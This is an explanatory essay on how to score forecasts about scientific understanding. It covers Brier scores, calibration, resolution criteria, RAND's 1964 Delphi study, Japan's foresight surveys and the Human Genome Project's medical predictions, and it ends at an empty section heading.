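# Forecasting progress toward scientific understanding when there is no clear measure of it

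## What it takes to score a forecast about understanding

A forecast about scientific understanding predicts that researchers will come to understand something, such as a disease, the brain or the inside of an AI model, by a certain date. Such forecasts are common because nearly every science aims at understanding. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened. This is easy for a rain forecast, because anyone can see whether it rained, but there is no equally direct way to see whether researchers have come to understand something.

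Suppose someone forecasts that scientists will understand sleep by 2040. When 2040 comes, doctors can tell from a brain recording when a patient is about to fall asleep, and they have drugs that reliably start and end sleep, but biologists still argue about why animals need to sleep. A sleep physician could fairly call the forecast right and an evolutionary biologist could fairly call it wrong, even though they agree on every fact about sleep, because they disagree about what "understand" means.

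More evidence would not make the judges agree, because scientific fields have different standards for understanding and judges apply their own field's. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) compared nine fields in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*. Physicists usually want a mathematical derivation and then a physical interpretation of it, preferably one that identifies causes. Chemists get much of their understanding from qualitative concepts, and switch between contradictory theories when it helps. Psychological theories mostly show how something could come about.

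### Resolution criteria, proxies and baselines

Forecasters deal with this problem by writing resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as the forecast coming true, by when, and who decides. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, require question writers to define their terms and name an authoritative source for the answer. Writers should also provide for borderline cases and for the chance that the source stops publishing. The platform's administrators, never the question's writer, decide the outcome, and they normally refuse a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle, a rule that would by itself exclude most questions about understanding.

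Metaculus's guidelines include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has defined how to tell one type of AI goal from another. When a question fails, Metaculus advises writers to ask several narrower ones. For example, instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", they might ask whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP ranking before 2050.

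A concretely worded question can still be hard to resolve. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it, as Juan Gil recounted in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. The forecasting platform Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The same researchers had an expert check 100 questions that their own AI system had written. Three had no valid answer because data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the permitted sources did not publish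 what the other two questions needed.

Operationalizing a vague goal means turning it into something that people can observe and judge. For sleep, one might ask whether, by the end of 2040, a published model will predict when people whose data were not used to build it fall asleep, to within five minutes, nine times out of ten. With a few more details specified, a clairvoyant could answer that question. But the model's accuracy is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and someone might reach it with a model that nobody can explain. Tightening the criteria tends to make a forecast easier to settle but less relevant to what people wanted to know. Using several proxies together reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

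The accuracy figure also needs a baseline, a simpler or cheaper method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. If guessing from each person's usual bedtime is nearly as accurate as the model, sleep researchers have learned very little from the model.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

The words forecasters use for uncertainty can be as vague as the word "understand". In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, meant odds of about 65%. When he asked colleagues what they had taken the phrase to mean, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recounted in the Wall Street Journal (2015). Stating forecasts as numerical probabilities removes this ambiguity and makes it possible to score them.

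The usual score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score. The figures here are on the modern scale.)

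Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16 by stating 0.8 and a worse score of 0.20 by stating 1.0.

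Whether a score is good depends on the base rate, which is how often comparable past forecasts came true. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who knew only the base rate could have answered 0.3 every time and scored 0.21, so that is the baseline for the forecaster's skill. Base rates can be very low for announced plans. Bosse and colleagues noticed that the answer to questions about whether a big institution would carry out a stated intention within three months was almost always no.

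Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, rain came only about half the time when the forecaster had put it at 80% or more. Someone who always forecasts the base rate is also well calibrated, so a good forecaster must also separate the events that will happen from those that will not, an ability that Bosse and colleagues call refinement. On their 1,499 questions, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but had a worse Brier score, 0.155 against 0.149, because its refinement was weaker.

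A single forecast is not enough to judge a forecaster. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare, the country's health insurance law. The court upheld it, and a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner objected that the market had left a 25% chance of that result. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 on every question, and compare a forecaster who answers 0.7 with one who answers 0.6. The better forecaster leads by only 0.01 per question on average, while chance typically shifts the gap by about 0.09 on each question. It takes more than 300 independent questions before the lead is two standard errors above zero. Hardly anyone will make 300 forecasts about understanding and live to see them settled, so a track record in this area has to come from pooling many people's forecasts or from using questions with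 much nearer dates.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Even a good scoring rule needs an observable outcome, and some philosophers thought understanding could not provide one. Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, dismissed understanding as a subjective by-product of science, as Krenn, Pollice and colleagues recount in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). If he was right, forecasts about understanding only predict a feeling.

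The philosopher Henk de Regt has worked out the best-known reply. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that fits the observations, does not contradict itself and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible, roughly, if the scientists concerned can use it. One sign that they can is that they see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a chemist might picture the regions where two molecules' electrons sit and see at once that the molecules will clash instead of bonding. This ability depends on the scientists' skill as well as on the theory, so one community can find a theory intelligible when another does not. The ability is sufficient for intelligibility but may not be necessary.

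The reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, seems able to meet all of de Regt's conditions, and that he never makes clear what it takes for an explanation to be "based on" a theory. The first objection matters a good deal for forecasting, because a judge cannot rule out just-so stories by checking an explanation only against facts its inventors already knew. Testing the explanation on new cases can rule them out. De Regt's conditions also require an intelligible theory, which is a problem for sciences that have few theories. Neuroscience, for example, has many models and almost no fundamental theory. De Regt and colleagues now suggest requiring an intelligible representation instead, a term that covers models as well as theories.

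De Regt also helped to turn the account into something like an exam. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as an ability that others can observe. Their reasoning is that scientists understand a lot through idealized models and false theories, so understanding cannot simply be a stock of true beliefs, and that teachers already judge it by what students can do. They distinguish three levels and a kind of question for each:

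- What-questions test whether someone has the relevant information. What is the charge of the electron?
- Why-questions test whether someone can build an explanation. Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?
- What-if questions test whether someone can use the explanation. What happens to the period of a weight bobbing on a spring if the spring gets stiffer, or if it breaks?

The more questions a person or machine answers correctly, the higher the score, with some questions counting for more. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, which seems right but makes it hard to settle a yes-or-no forecast by a deadline. Barman and colleagues concede that it can be hard to say how much understanding is enough when experts disagree on the criteria. A forecaster still has to choose a threshold, which will be somewhat arbitrary but can be defended on the grounds that everyone could see it beforehand.

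### Four kinds of milestone

The exam gives forecasters four kinds of milestone to predict. What-questions correspond to a map milestone, which researchers reach when they have collected the data. What-if questions correspond to two milestones. People reach a prediction milestone when they correctly answer questions about new cases that nobody has interfered with. Other what-if questions ask what would happen if someone changed the system, and people reach an intervention milestone when they make the change and get the result they intended. Why-questions correspond to an explanation milestone, which people reach when they can say why the system behaves as it does. The forecast about sleep then becomes four forecasts, all with the same deadline.

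| Milestone | What might have to happen by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|
| Map | A public database holds whole-night brain recordings from 100,000 people. |
| Prediction | A model predicts when people new to it will fall asleep, and beats a guess from their usual bedtime. |
| Intervention | In a randomized trial, a treatment restores normal sleep in most patients with chronic insomnia. |
| Explanation | Physiologists who have studied a published account of sleep answer unseen why-questions about it better than they did before. |

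The row on explanation draws on a dispute about how to test understanding. Krenn and colleagues proposed that a referee question a teacher and a student separately, and credit the teacher with understanding if the student's explanations are as good as the teacher's. Barman and colleagues replied that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass, and preferred to test the student before and after the lesson. This test still needs someone who knows the right answers, and at the edge of a science there may be no such person. Scoring a forecast without a known answer is a separate problem.

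Fields can reach the four milestones in different orders. Meteorologists can map the weather, predict it some days ahead and explain why a cold front brings rain, but they cannot stop a storm. Engineers built early steam engines and worked to stop the boilers exploding long before anyone had formulated thermodynamics. Explanation is the milestone most easily left out, because results can be useful without it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats prediction and intervention as practical purposes of research, and understanding as something more, which requires people to be able to explain a claim, challenge it and if necessary reject it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) instead defines understanding as having a compact and accurate mental model, which shows chiefly in answers to what-if questions, and treats explaining as the separate act of passing that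 model on. On this view, a person could understand sleep but be very bad at explaining it. A forecaster who cares about one of these abilities should say which one.

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model computes internally and why it gives its outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to reverse-engineer the internal parts of a neural network and how they work together. The field states its goals as understanding because neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Training on large amounts of data shapes them, and no engineer plans how they should do a task. Researchers can read every number in a network, repeat any experiment exactly and alter any part at will, and still not know how the network does what it does. They start with the kind of complete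 raw map that would be an achievement worth forecasting in most sciences, but they lack an account of the features, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts or properties of the input. They look for these features with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Predicting a network's outputs is not a safe substitute for that account because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, an explanation can reproduce the outputs without matching the steps by which the network reaches them.

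## Expert panels that put dates on discoveries, from 1964

In the early 1960s, planners had almost no tested way to predict when science would reach a given goal. Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried to provide one in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Working with the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US military, they asked six panels of experts to look up to 50 years ahead. One panel covered scientific breakthroughs, and the others covered population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

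### The Delphi method

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which collects a group's opinions without letting its members meet. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the answers, without names but with the reasons dissenters gave, and ask for new answers. Gordon and Helmer hoped this would stop persuasive speakers from swaying a panel and make it easier for experts to change their minds. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those were RAND staff or consultants.

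The breakthroughs panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. In the first, the experts listed inventions and discoveries that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, 49 in all. In the second, they gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods, or never. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of having happened. A 2023 survey of AI researchers still asked for dates in this way. Gordon and Helmer then took the median of those years for each item. In the third round they announced a consensus on 10 items, chose 17 others to reconsider, reworded some of them, and asked experts with unusual dates for their reasons. In the fourth they showed the panel the majority view and the minority's reasons on the items still in dispute, and asked again.

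The table follows three items. It gives the median year, with the range covering the middle half of the answers in parentheses.

| Item, shortened | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | consensus announced | – |
| Control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread, accepted use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

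The date for personality drugs moved 67 years closer in about four months, although no discovery had prompted the change. Gordon and Helmer suspected that their more precise wording had helped narrow the ranges, but they could not tell whether it had also moved the medians, and the panel's membership had changed between rounds. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Decades later, Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* measured the effect of repeating the questions in a Japanese Delphi survey. In the second round, the forecast dates for about a fifth of the topics moved later by two or three years, and the range of answers narrowed for about half. The narrower ranges show that the experts agreed more closely, but don't establish that their dates were right.

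### What became of the 1964 dates

The panel did well on hereditary defects, for which its median date was 2000. That year, doctors in Paris reported that they had restored the immune systems of babies with a severe inherited disorder by adding a working gene to their bone marrow cells. The panel did badly on controlled fusion power. Its final list of 31 breakthroughs is in order of median date, with fusion between personality drugs (1983) and hereditary defects (2000), but no fusion plant was supplying electricity by 2000.

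Other items are much harder to score. Tranquillizers such as Valium were very widely used before 1983, but it is debatable whether calming people changes their personality. Weather forecasts have improved decade by decade, with no single year in which they became "reliable". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser gives the weather item as an example of vague wording. Another of his examples from the 1964 list is a central data storage facility with "wide access". He points out that the internet made this come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

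The weather item changed again before it reached that review. Muehlhauser took it from a database of old forecasts, which lists it as a prediction that reliable weather forecasts will be in use "between 1972 and 1988". Those years are the lower and upper quartiles of the panel's answers. They show how much the experts disagreed, and there may be no expert who predicted that window.

Only one of the 31 breakthroughs was plainly a forecast of understanding. It was a reform of physical theory that would end the confusion in "quantum relativity" and simplify the theory of particles. Judging by its place in the list, the panel's median date for it was between 1975 and 1983. Physicists completed the Standard Model during the 1970s. It accounts for a great many particles with a much smaller set of basic ones, so the predicted simplification arrived roughly on time. But the model leaves out gravity,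 and physicists did not also arrive at an accepted theory joining quantum mechanics to general relativity. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on which part the judge cares about and what the panel meant by "quantum relativity".

The automation panel defined a similar word more carefully. One of its items was a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, with comprehending defined in a note as being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. A judge can check that without deciding whether machines understand anything.

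### Japan's surveys and their judges

Japan has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, each looking 30 years ahead. The first had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149, with roughly 2,400 responses to each. The wording of a topic normally shows which stage it concerns: explaining a phenomenon, developing a technique, putting it to practical use, or its widespread use.

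Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) checked the forecasts from the country's first five surveys, which most organizers of such exercises don't do. Twelve expert panels set up for its ninth survey judged the status of the earlier topics as of the end of 2009. *The 9th Delphi Survey* (NISTEP, 2010) gives the counts, and the percentages for all five surveys together are calculated from them.

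| Survey | Topics judged | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Rate, full only | Rate, full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 615 | 217 | 223 | 175 | 35% | 72% |
| 1977 | 645 | 185 | 259 | 201 | 29% | 69% |
| 1982 | 779 | 195 | 379 | 205 | 25% | 74% |
| 1987 | 1,018 | 172 | 527 | 319 | 17% | 69% |
| 1992 | 995 | 95 | 596 | 304 | 10% | 69% |
| All | 4,052 | 864 | 1,984 | 1,204 | 21% | 70% |

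People usually quote the 70% figure, which hardly changes from survey to survey, while the share of topics fully realized falls from 35% to 10%. That share falls partly because topics in the later surveys had less time to come true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares verdicts reached about 20 years after each survey, and full realization still falls, from 28% to 10%. The later surveys had far fewer topics with near dates and more about widespread use, which depends on society as well as technology and which judges often marked as partly realized.

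NISTEP's judges could mark a topic as partly realized if it contained several claims and only some had come true, if part of what it required had been achieved, or if its wording was so unquantified that it could be read either way. The third ground let judges count a forecast as a success even when it would be too vague to score under strict rules.

The judges also ignored the predicted year, as long as it fell before the end of 2009. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had come true. A topic predicted for 1985 that came true in 2008 therefore counts as realized. Topics with predicted dates after 2009 were counted only if they had already come true, at least in part. The 1992 survey had 73 of these early successes, and excluding them lowers its rate only from 69% to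 67%.

Topics with more distant expected dates were less likely to come true. In the first three surveys, more than 80% of the topics expected within 15 years came true at least in part by 2009. The figure was about 70% for those expected in 16 to 20 years, about half for 21 to 25 years, and a little over 30% for those near the 30-year limit. Some of this decline comes from the way NISTEP scored the forecasts, because topics with distant dates had less time to arrive late and still count.

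### The missing rate for understanding

The realization rate for topics about elucidating something would be the nearest thing to a base rate for goals stated as understanding. The Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics by stage and found that elucidation made up only 1% of the first survey and 6% of the fifth. But its summary doesn't give realization rates by stage, and NISTEP's evaluation breaks its rates down only by field, importance and predicted date.

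Verdicts on individual topics show how the judges treated such goals. In 1992 the experts expected researchers to clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons by 2018, and the neurobiological basis of human emotion by 2017. The judges marked both as partly realized by the end of 2009, so Yokoo lists them among 13 topics that came true more than five years early, all only in part. Probably few neuroscientists in 2009 thought the link between thought and neurons had been clarified. The judges also gave partial credit to topics on the mechanism of ageing and on how nearly all types of cancer begin. Sequencing all human DNA, a mapping milestone with a clear endpoint, was one of the few topics fully realized ahead of its date.

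Cancer is another case where understanding advanced faster than the ability to intervene. In 1977 the experts expected that practical ways to stop tumours from spreading would exist by 1993. Each of the next three surveys pushed the date back, and the ninth put it at 2023, with general clinical use in 2032. In all five surveys, the experts placed the goal between 13 and 21 years away. Yokoo notes that researchers were steadily working out how cells become malignant during this time.

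A later check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), was more thorough about evidence. Staff looked for press releases and news reports on 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys. They sent the topics they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and people with experience of past surveys made the final decisions. The result was again about 70%, and "definition unclear, but realized to some extent" was still an accepted reason for partial credit.

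### How partial credit changes a hit rate

In the first five surveys taken together, about 20% of the topics came true, 50% partly came true and 30% did not. The hit rate is therefore about 70% if partial success counts in full, 45% if it counts as half and 20% if it doesn't count.

The choice can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose Anna gave each of the ten topics a 70% chance and Ben gave each 20%.

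| Partial success counts as | Anna's Brier score (70%) | Ben's Brier score (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Failure | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Under the generous rule, Anna does better than the 0.25 someone would score by always answering 50%, while Ben does much worse. Under the strict rule, the results are reversed. If they had different rules in mind, neither was wrong about the science. A forecaster who uses the Japanese 70% as a base rate therefore needs to use the Japanese scoring too, and should expect something nearer 20% if the judge requires full success.

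Narrower questions of the kind Metaculus recommends would avoid much of this trouble. They would help less when a question uses a word like "elucidate", because each narrower question may still require someone to make the same judgment about how much explanation is enough.

### Missing probabilities and baselines

Muehlhauser also complains that most long-range exercises gave little or no indication of confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. Gordon and Helmer did ask for probabilities, but they reported their results mainly as median dates. A median date, read as a forecast, gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then, so it gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens by then. The only useful test is whether about half of the events happened by their dates. NISTEP's judges could not run that test on the Japanese topics because they did not compare predicted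 years with actual ones.

We also can't tell whether a 70% hit rate took any expertise without a baseline from the same year, such as the guesses of educated laypeople or a simple extrapolation of trends. The experts could also influence which forecasts came true. NISTEP found that topics they had rated as more important came true more often, and suggested that those topics had received priority. That may be good for research policy, but it makes the hit rate a poorer measure of foresight.

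Forecasters also usually had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could discover, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked their forecasts. He found no large, varied set of forecasts ten or more years ahead that avoided all these problems. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts came closest, since its questions had fixed answers that allowed a comparison with random guessing. But only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005.

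Defenders of these exercises judged them by a different standard. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that a forecast should be valued for helping planners distinguish unavoidable uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer likewise did not claim that their dates were reliable, and hoped mainly to reduce surprise. A panel can serve that purpose even if many of its dates are wrong, but a planner choosing between two forecasters still needs to know which has been right more often.

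## The human genome and the promised cures, 1990 to today

The Human Genome Project, an international research programme that began in October 1990, did most of the sequencing of human DNA, one of the clearest successes in the Japanese surveys. A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, and the human genome is about three billion chemical letters long. The project's leaders promised to read those letters in order, which is a map milestone. They also promised that the sequence would transform medicine, which would require prediction and intervention as well, but they were much vaguer about what would count as success there.

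### The sequence

American planners allowed 15 years for the Human Genome Project and estimated that it would cost $3 billion. In a lecture, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), Francis Collins, the geneticist who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute from 1993 to 2008, listed four conditions for the final product. At least 99.99% of the letters had to be correct. Researchers had to assemble the short fragments they read into long stretches that matched the real genome, and put the results in a public database within 24 hours. The fourth and vaguest condition was that the sequence be "affordable".

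The project also had intermediate targets. Geneticists finished one of them, a map of landmarks along the genome, a year early and with four to six times the detail the 1990 plan required. In 1998 the project's leaders moved the final deadline from 2005 to 2003, and they announced the finished sequence on 14 April 2003. About 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that nobody could yet read reliably, and researchers did not fill those gaps until 2022. Hardly anyone considers the project 19 years late, even though Collins had promised the "complete" sequence, because the 2003 version was accurate and contained nearly all the genes.

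Even basic facts about the genome, such as the number of genes, surprised the researchers sequencing it. In 1999 Collins put the number at about 80,000. Geneticists went on to place bets on it, and by 2010 the count was about 21,500, as Connor (2010) reported in the *Independent*.

### Promises with and without dates

In his lecture, Collins also described an imaginary patient in 2010. John is 23, smokes and has high cholesterol. His father died at 48, and the family has a history of heart attacks. John takes 15 genetic tests, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. He learns that his risk is 2.5 times the average for coronary artery disease, 4 times for colon cancer and 6 times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs that suit his genes and bring his heart risk back to normal, and John quits smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

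President Bill Clinton made a much larger promise when he announced the first draft of the sequence on 26 June 2000. He said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000) also records his prediction that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, spoke of "at least the potential" to end cancer deaths "during our lifetimes". More than 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, but neither forecast has failed, because Clinton gave no deadline and Venter spoke only of a potential.

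Clinton did give a date for the map. He said that researchers would complete a virtually error-free sequence before the 50th anniversary of the discovery of the double helix. They beat the anniversary of the published discovery, 25 April 2003, by 11 days. (James Watson and Francis Crick had actually worked out the structure on 28 February 1953, and by that count the sequence was six weeks late.)

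Less than an hour after the speech, a journalist asked when the medical breakthroughs would come. Venter hoped for some within a few years but said nobody could predict which diseases would benefit first. Collins was bolder, according to the *White House Press Briefing* (2000). He said that within 10 years, the discovery of genes involved in common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease would let people find out which conditions they were at increased risk of. He predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in "another 15 or 20 years".

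Collins also listed predictions for 2010, 2020 and 2030, and showed the lists again in a 2010 talk, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, had reported several of the predictions with the same dates when he presented them at a forum in Lyon in 2001, so he did not write the lists with hindsight.

### Scoring the list for 2010

Collins scored the first list himself in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010). He noted that Clinton had "wisely" given no timetable, and judged that all six of his own predictions had come true, "with some caveats". Critics reviewed the same list a few days later in a blog post, *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010).

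| Prediction for 2010 | In its favour | The critics' answer | Wording that both sides can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests available for a dozen conditions | Laboratories offered far more than a dozen | It is unclear how accurate they are | "available", "predictive" |
| Interventions to reduce risk available for several of these | Frequent colonoscopies for people at high risk of colon cancer | For obesity and type 2 diabetes, the interventions are diet and exercise | "several", "interventions" |
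| Many primary-care providers begin to practise genetic medicine | Some family doctors ordered genetic tests | The meaning of "genetic medicine" is unclear | "many", "begin" |
| Genetic testing of IVF embryos widely available and fiercely debated | Clinics in many countries offered it | Other advances made it possible, not the genome project | "widely" |
| A ban on genetic discrimination in the US | Congress passed one in 2008 | Nobody knows how well it will work | "ban" |
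| Access to genetic medicine still unequal | Nobody disputes it | Anyone could have predicted it | None |

The first item is easier to satisfy than Collins's predictions elsewhere, because it requires only "a dozen conditions", whereas he had told journalists about common illnesses. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, which he wrote with McKusick and Jegalian, likewise predicted tests for "many common conditions" by 2010. The item was probably already true in 2000 if rare disorders caused by a single gene count, since doctors could then test for Huntington's disease and inherited forms of breast and colon cancer, among others. If only common illnesses count, Collins's own article is evidence against it, where he wrote that the ability to make meaningful predictions was "still quite limited".

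The second item has the same weakness. In his 1999 lecture, Collins had already named three inherited disorders that doctors could treat successfully after diagnosis, including one in which iron builds up in the body. A forecast that is already true when it is made is no evidence of foresight, so good resolution criteria would have required something new, such as a test developed after 2000 for a common disease.

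The item on primary care is the weakest of the six. Collins conceded that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals", although that could be true even if "many" doctors had "begun". More than a decade later, Laura Hercher, a researcher in human genetics, told the trade magazine GEN that doctors still reported feeling uncomfortable interpreting genetic results.

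The item on discrimination in Collins's list exists in two versions. In April 2010 he wrote that he was reproducing the list verbatim, with "a ban on genetic discrimination". His slides from that June instead have "reasonably effective" federal solutions to discrimination and privacy. The 2008 law is a partial ban, since it covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance. Whether it is reasonably effective has to be judged separately. Anyone who scores an old forecast therefore has to establish its original wording first.

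Collins also chose which predictions to score. He left out John's personalized drugs and a prediction that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. GEN marked the gene therapy prediction as slightly late because the US regulator approved its first gene therapies for inherited diseases in 2017 and 2019. A judge who counted the babies treated in Paris as a success would have called the prediction true in 2000, although the treatment later gave some of those children leukaemia.

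Joyner and Paneth (2019), a Mayo Clinic physician and an epidemiologist, were far harsher, but they were judging the 1999 lecture. It contains a diagram of what should follow once researchers find a disease gene: diagnosis, prevention, matching drugs to patients, gene therapy and new drugs. They found every step disappointing, at least for common diseases. Genetic tests predicted disease well only for a few powerful variants, such as those in the BRCA genes for breast cancer. Trials that used patients' genes to set their dose of the blood thinner warfarin had found no benefit. A review of 18 studies did not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks. Since 1999, nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, as John's was supposed to, and smoking alone multiplies it by at least 20.

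Joyner and Paneth's main complaint was that the project had not visibly improved life expectancy or any other measure of public health. That is a much higher standard than "available", because a test can be on sale without making anyone healthier. Collins and his critics largely agree about the situation in 2010, including that most patients' care had not changed. Joyner and Paneth were somewhat unfair in one respect, since Collins had said in 1999 that new drugs and gene therapies would generally need many more years of research.

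### The items for 2020 and beyond

| Prediction for 2020 | What had happened by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-based designer drugs for diabetes, hypertension and other conditions coming on the market | Few new drugs for these conditions had come from genetic studies of patients | Depends on "gene-based" |
| Cancer therapy precisely targeted to a tumour's molecular fingerprint | Routine in some lung, breast and bowel cancers | Partly true |
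| Genetic matching of drugs to patients standard practice for many drugs | Testing before prescription was still "relatively rare" | Mostly false |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed, new therapies under study, society's views shifting | Psychiatrists still diagnosed from symptoms | First part false, the rest almost impossible to get wrong |
| New technology suggests that changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm could be safe | An international commission advised against using it for pregnancies | Depends on "suggests" and "could" |

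The first item could have been true before Collins wrote it, because insulin treats diabetes and his 1999 lecture counted human insulin made by genetically altered microbes, on sale since 1982, as a gene-based drug. If the item means drugs aimed at genes that researchers found by studying patients' genomes, it mostly failed. Collins and colleagues had also made a stricter version of the cancer prediction, that "every tumor" would get a molecular fingerprint and a therapy to match. Doctors did not do this for every tumour in 2020. Joyner and Paneth cite a randomized trial in which choosing drugs by tumour sequencing did no better than conventional treatment, and note that only a very small share of patients have tumours with a clear target.

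GEN reviewed these predictions in 2021 and concluded that they had been "fairly accurate overall". It had asked experts, several of whom had a financial interest in the answer. The oncologist who judged the cancer prediction ran a DNA sequencing company, and the expert who judged the gene therapy prediction ran a gene therapy company. Mary Relling, who gave the unfavourable verdict on matching drugs to patients, worked at a children's hospital.

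The few predictions that contain a number are much easier to score. Collins expected sequencing a person's genome to cost less than $1,000 by 2030, and the sequencing company Illumina announced that it had reached that price in 2014. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which kept the project's public archive, predicted that the number of drugs, roughly 500 in 2000, would increase at least sixfold by 2020, but the US regulator approved only about 640 new drugs in those two decades. Collins also predicted an average life span of 90 by 2030. Life expectancy in 2024 was about 79 in the United States and about 84 in Japan, so this prediction will almost certainly fail.

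Progress on his other predictions for 2030 is mixed at the end of 2026. People have seriously debated whether humans should take charge of their own evolution since at least 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Gene therapies exist for a growing number of rare diseases, but it is unclear whether that number counts as "many". Health care built on each patient's genome is far from "the norm". Collins also expected a full computer model of a human cell to replace many laboratory experiments. Researchers published a model of a whole bacterial cell in 2012, but it was of one of the simplest bacteria known, with about a fortieth as many genes as a human. For 2040, he predicted that gene therapies or gene-based drugs would be available for "most diseases". Whether that prediction comes true will depend on whether the judge counts diseases or patients, since most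 genetic diseases are rare.

In 2020, Collins's old institute forecast understanding directly. One of its ten "bold predictions" for 2030, in the version reprinted by the Deccan Herald, is that "the biological function(s) of every human gene will be known". A judge could count the genes with no known function, but it would be much harder to decide whether researchers know all the functions of a gene that does different things in different tissues.

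### Why common diseases were so hard to predict

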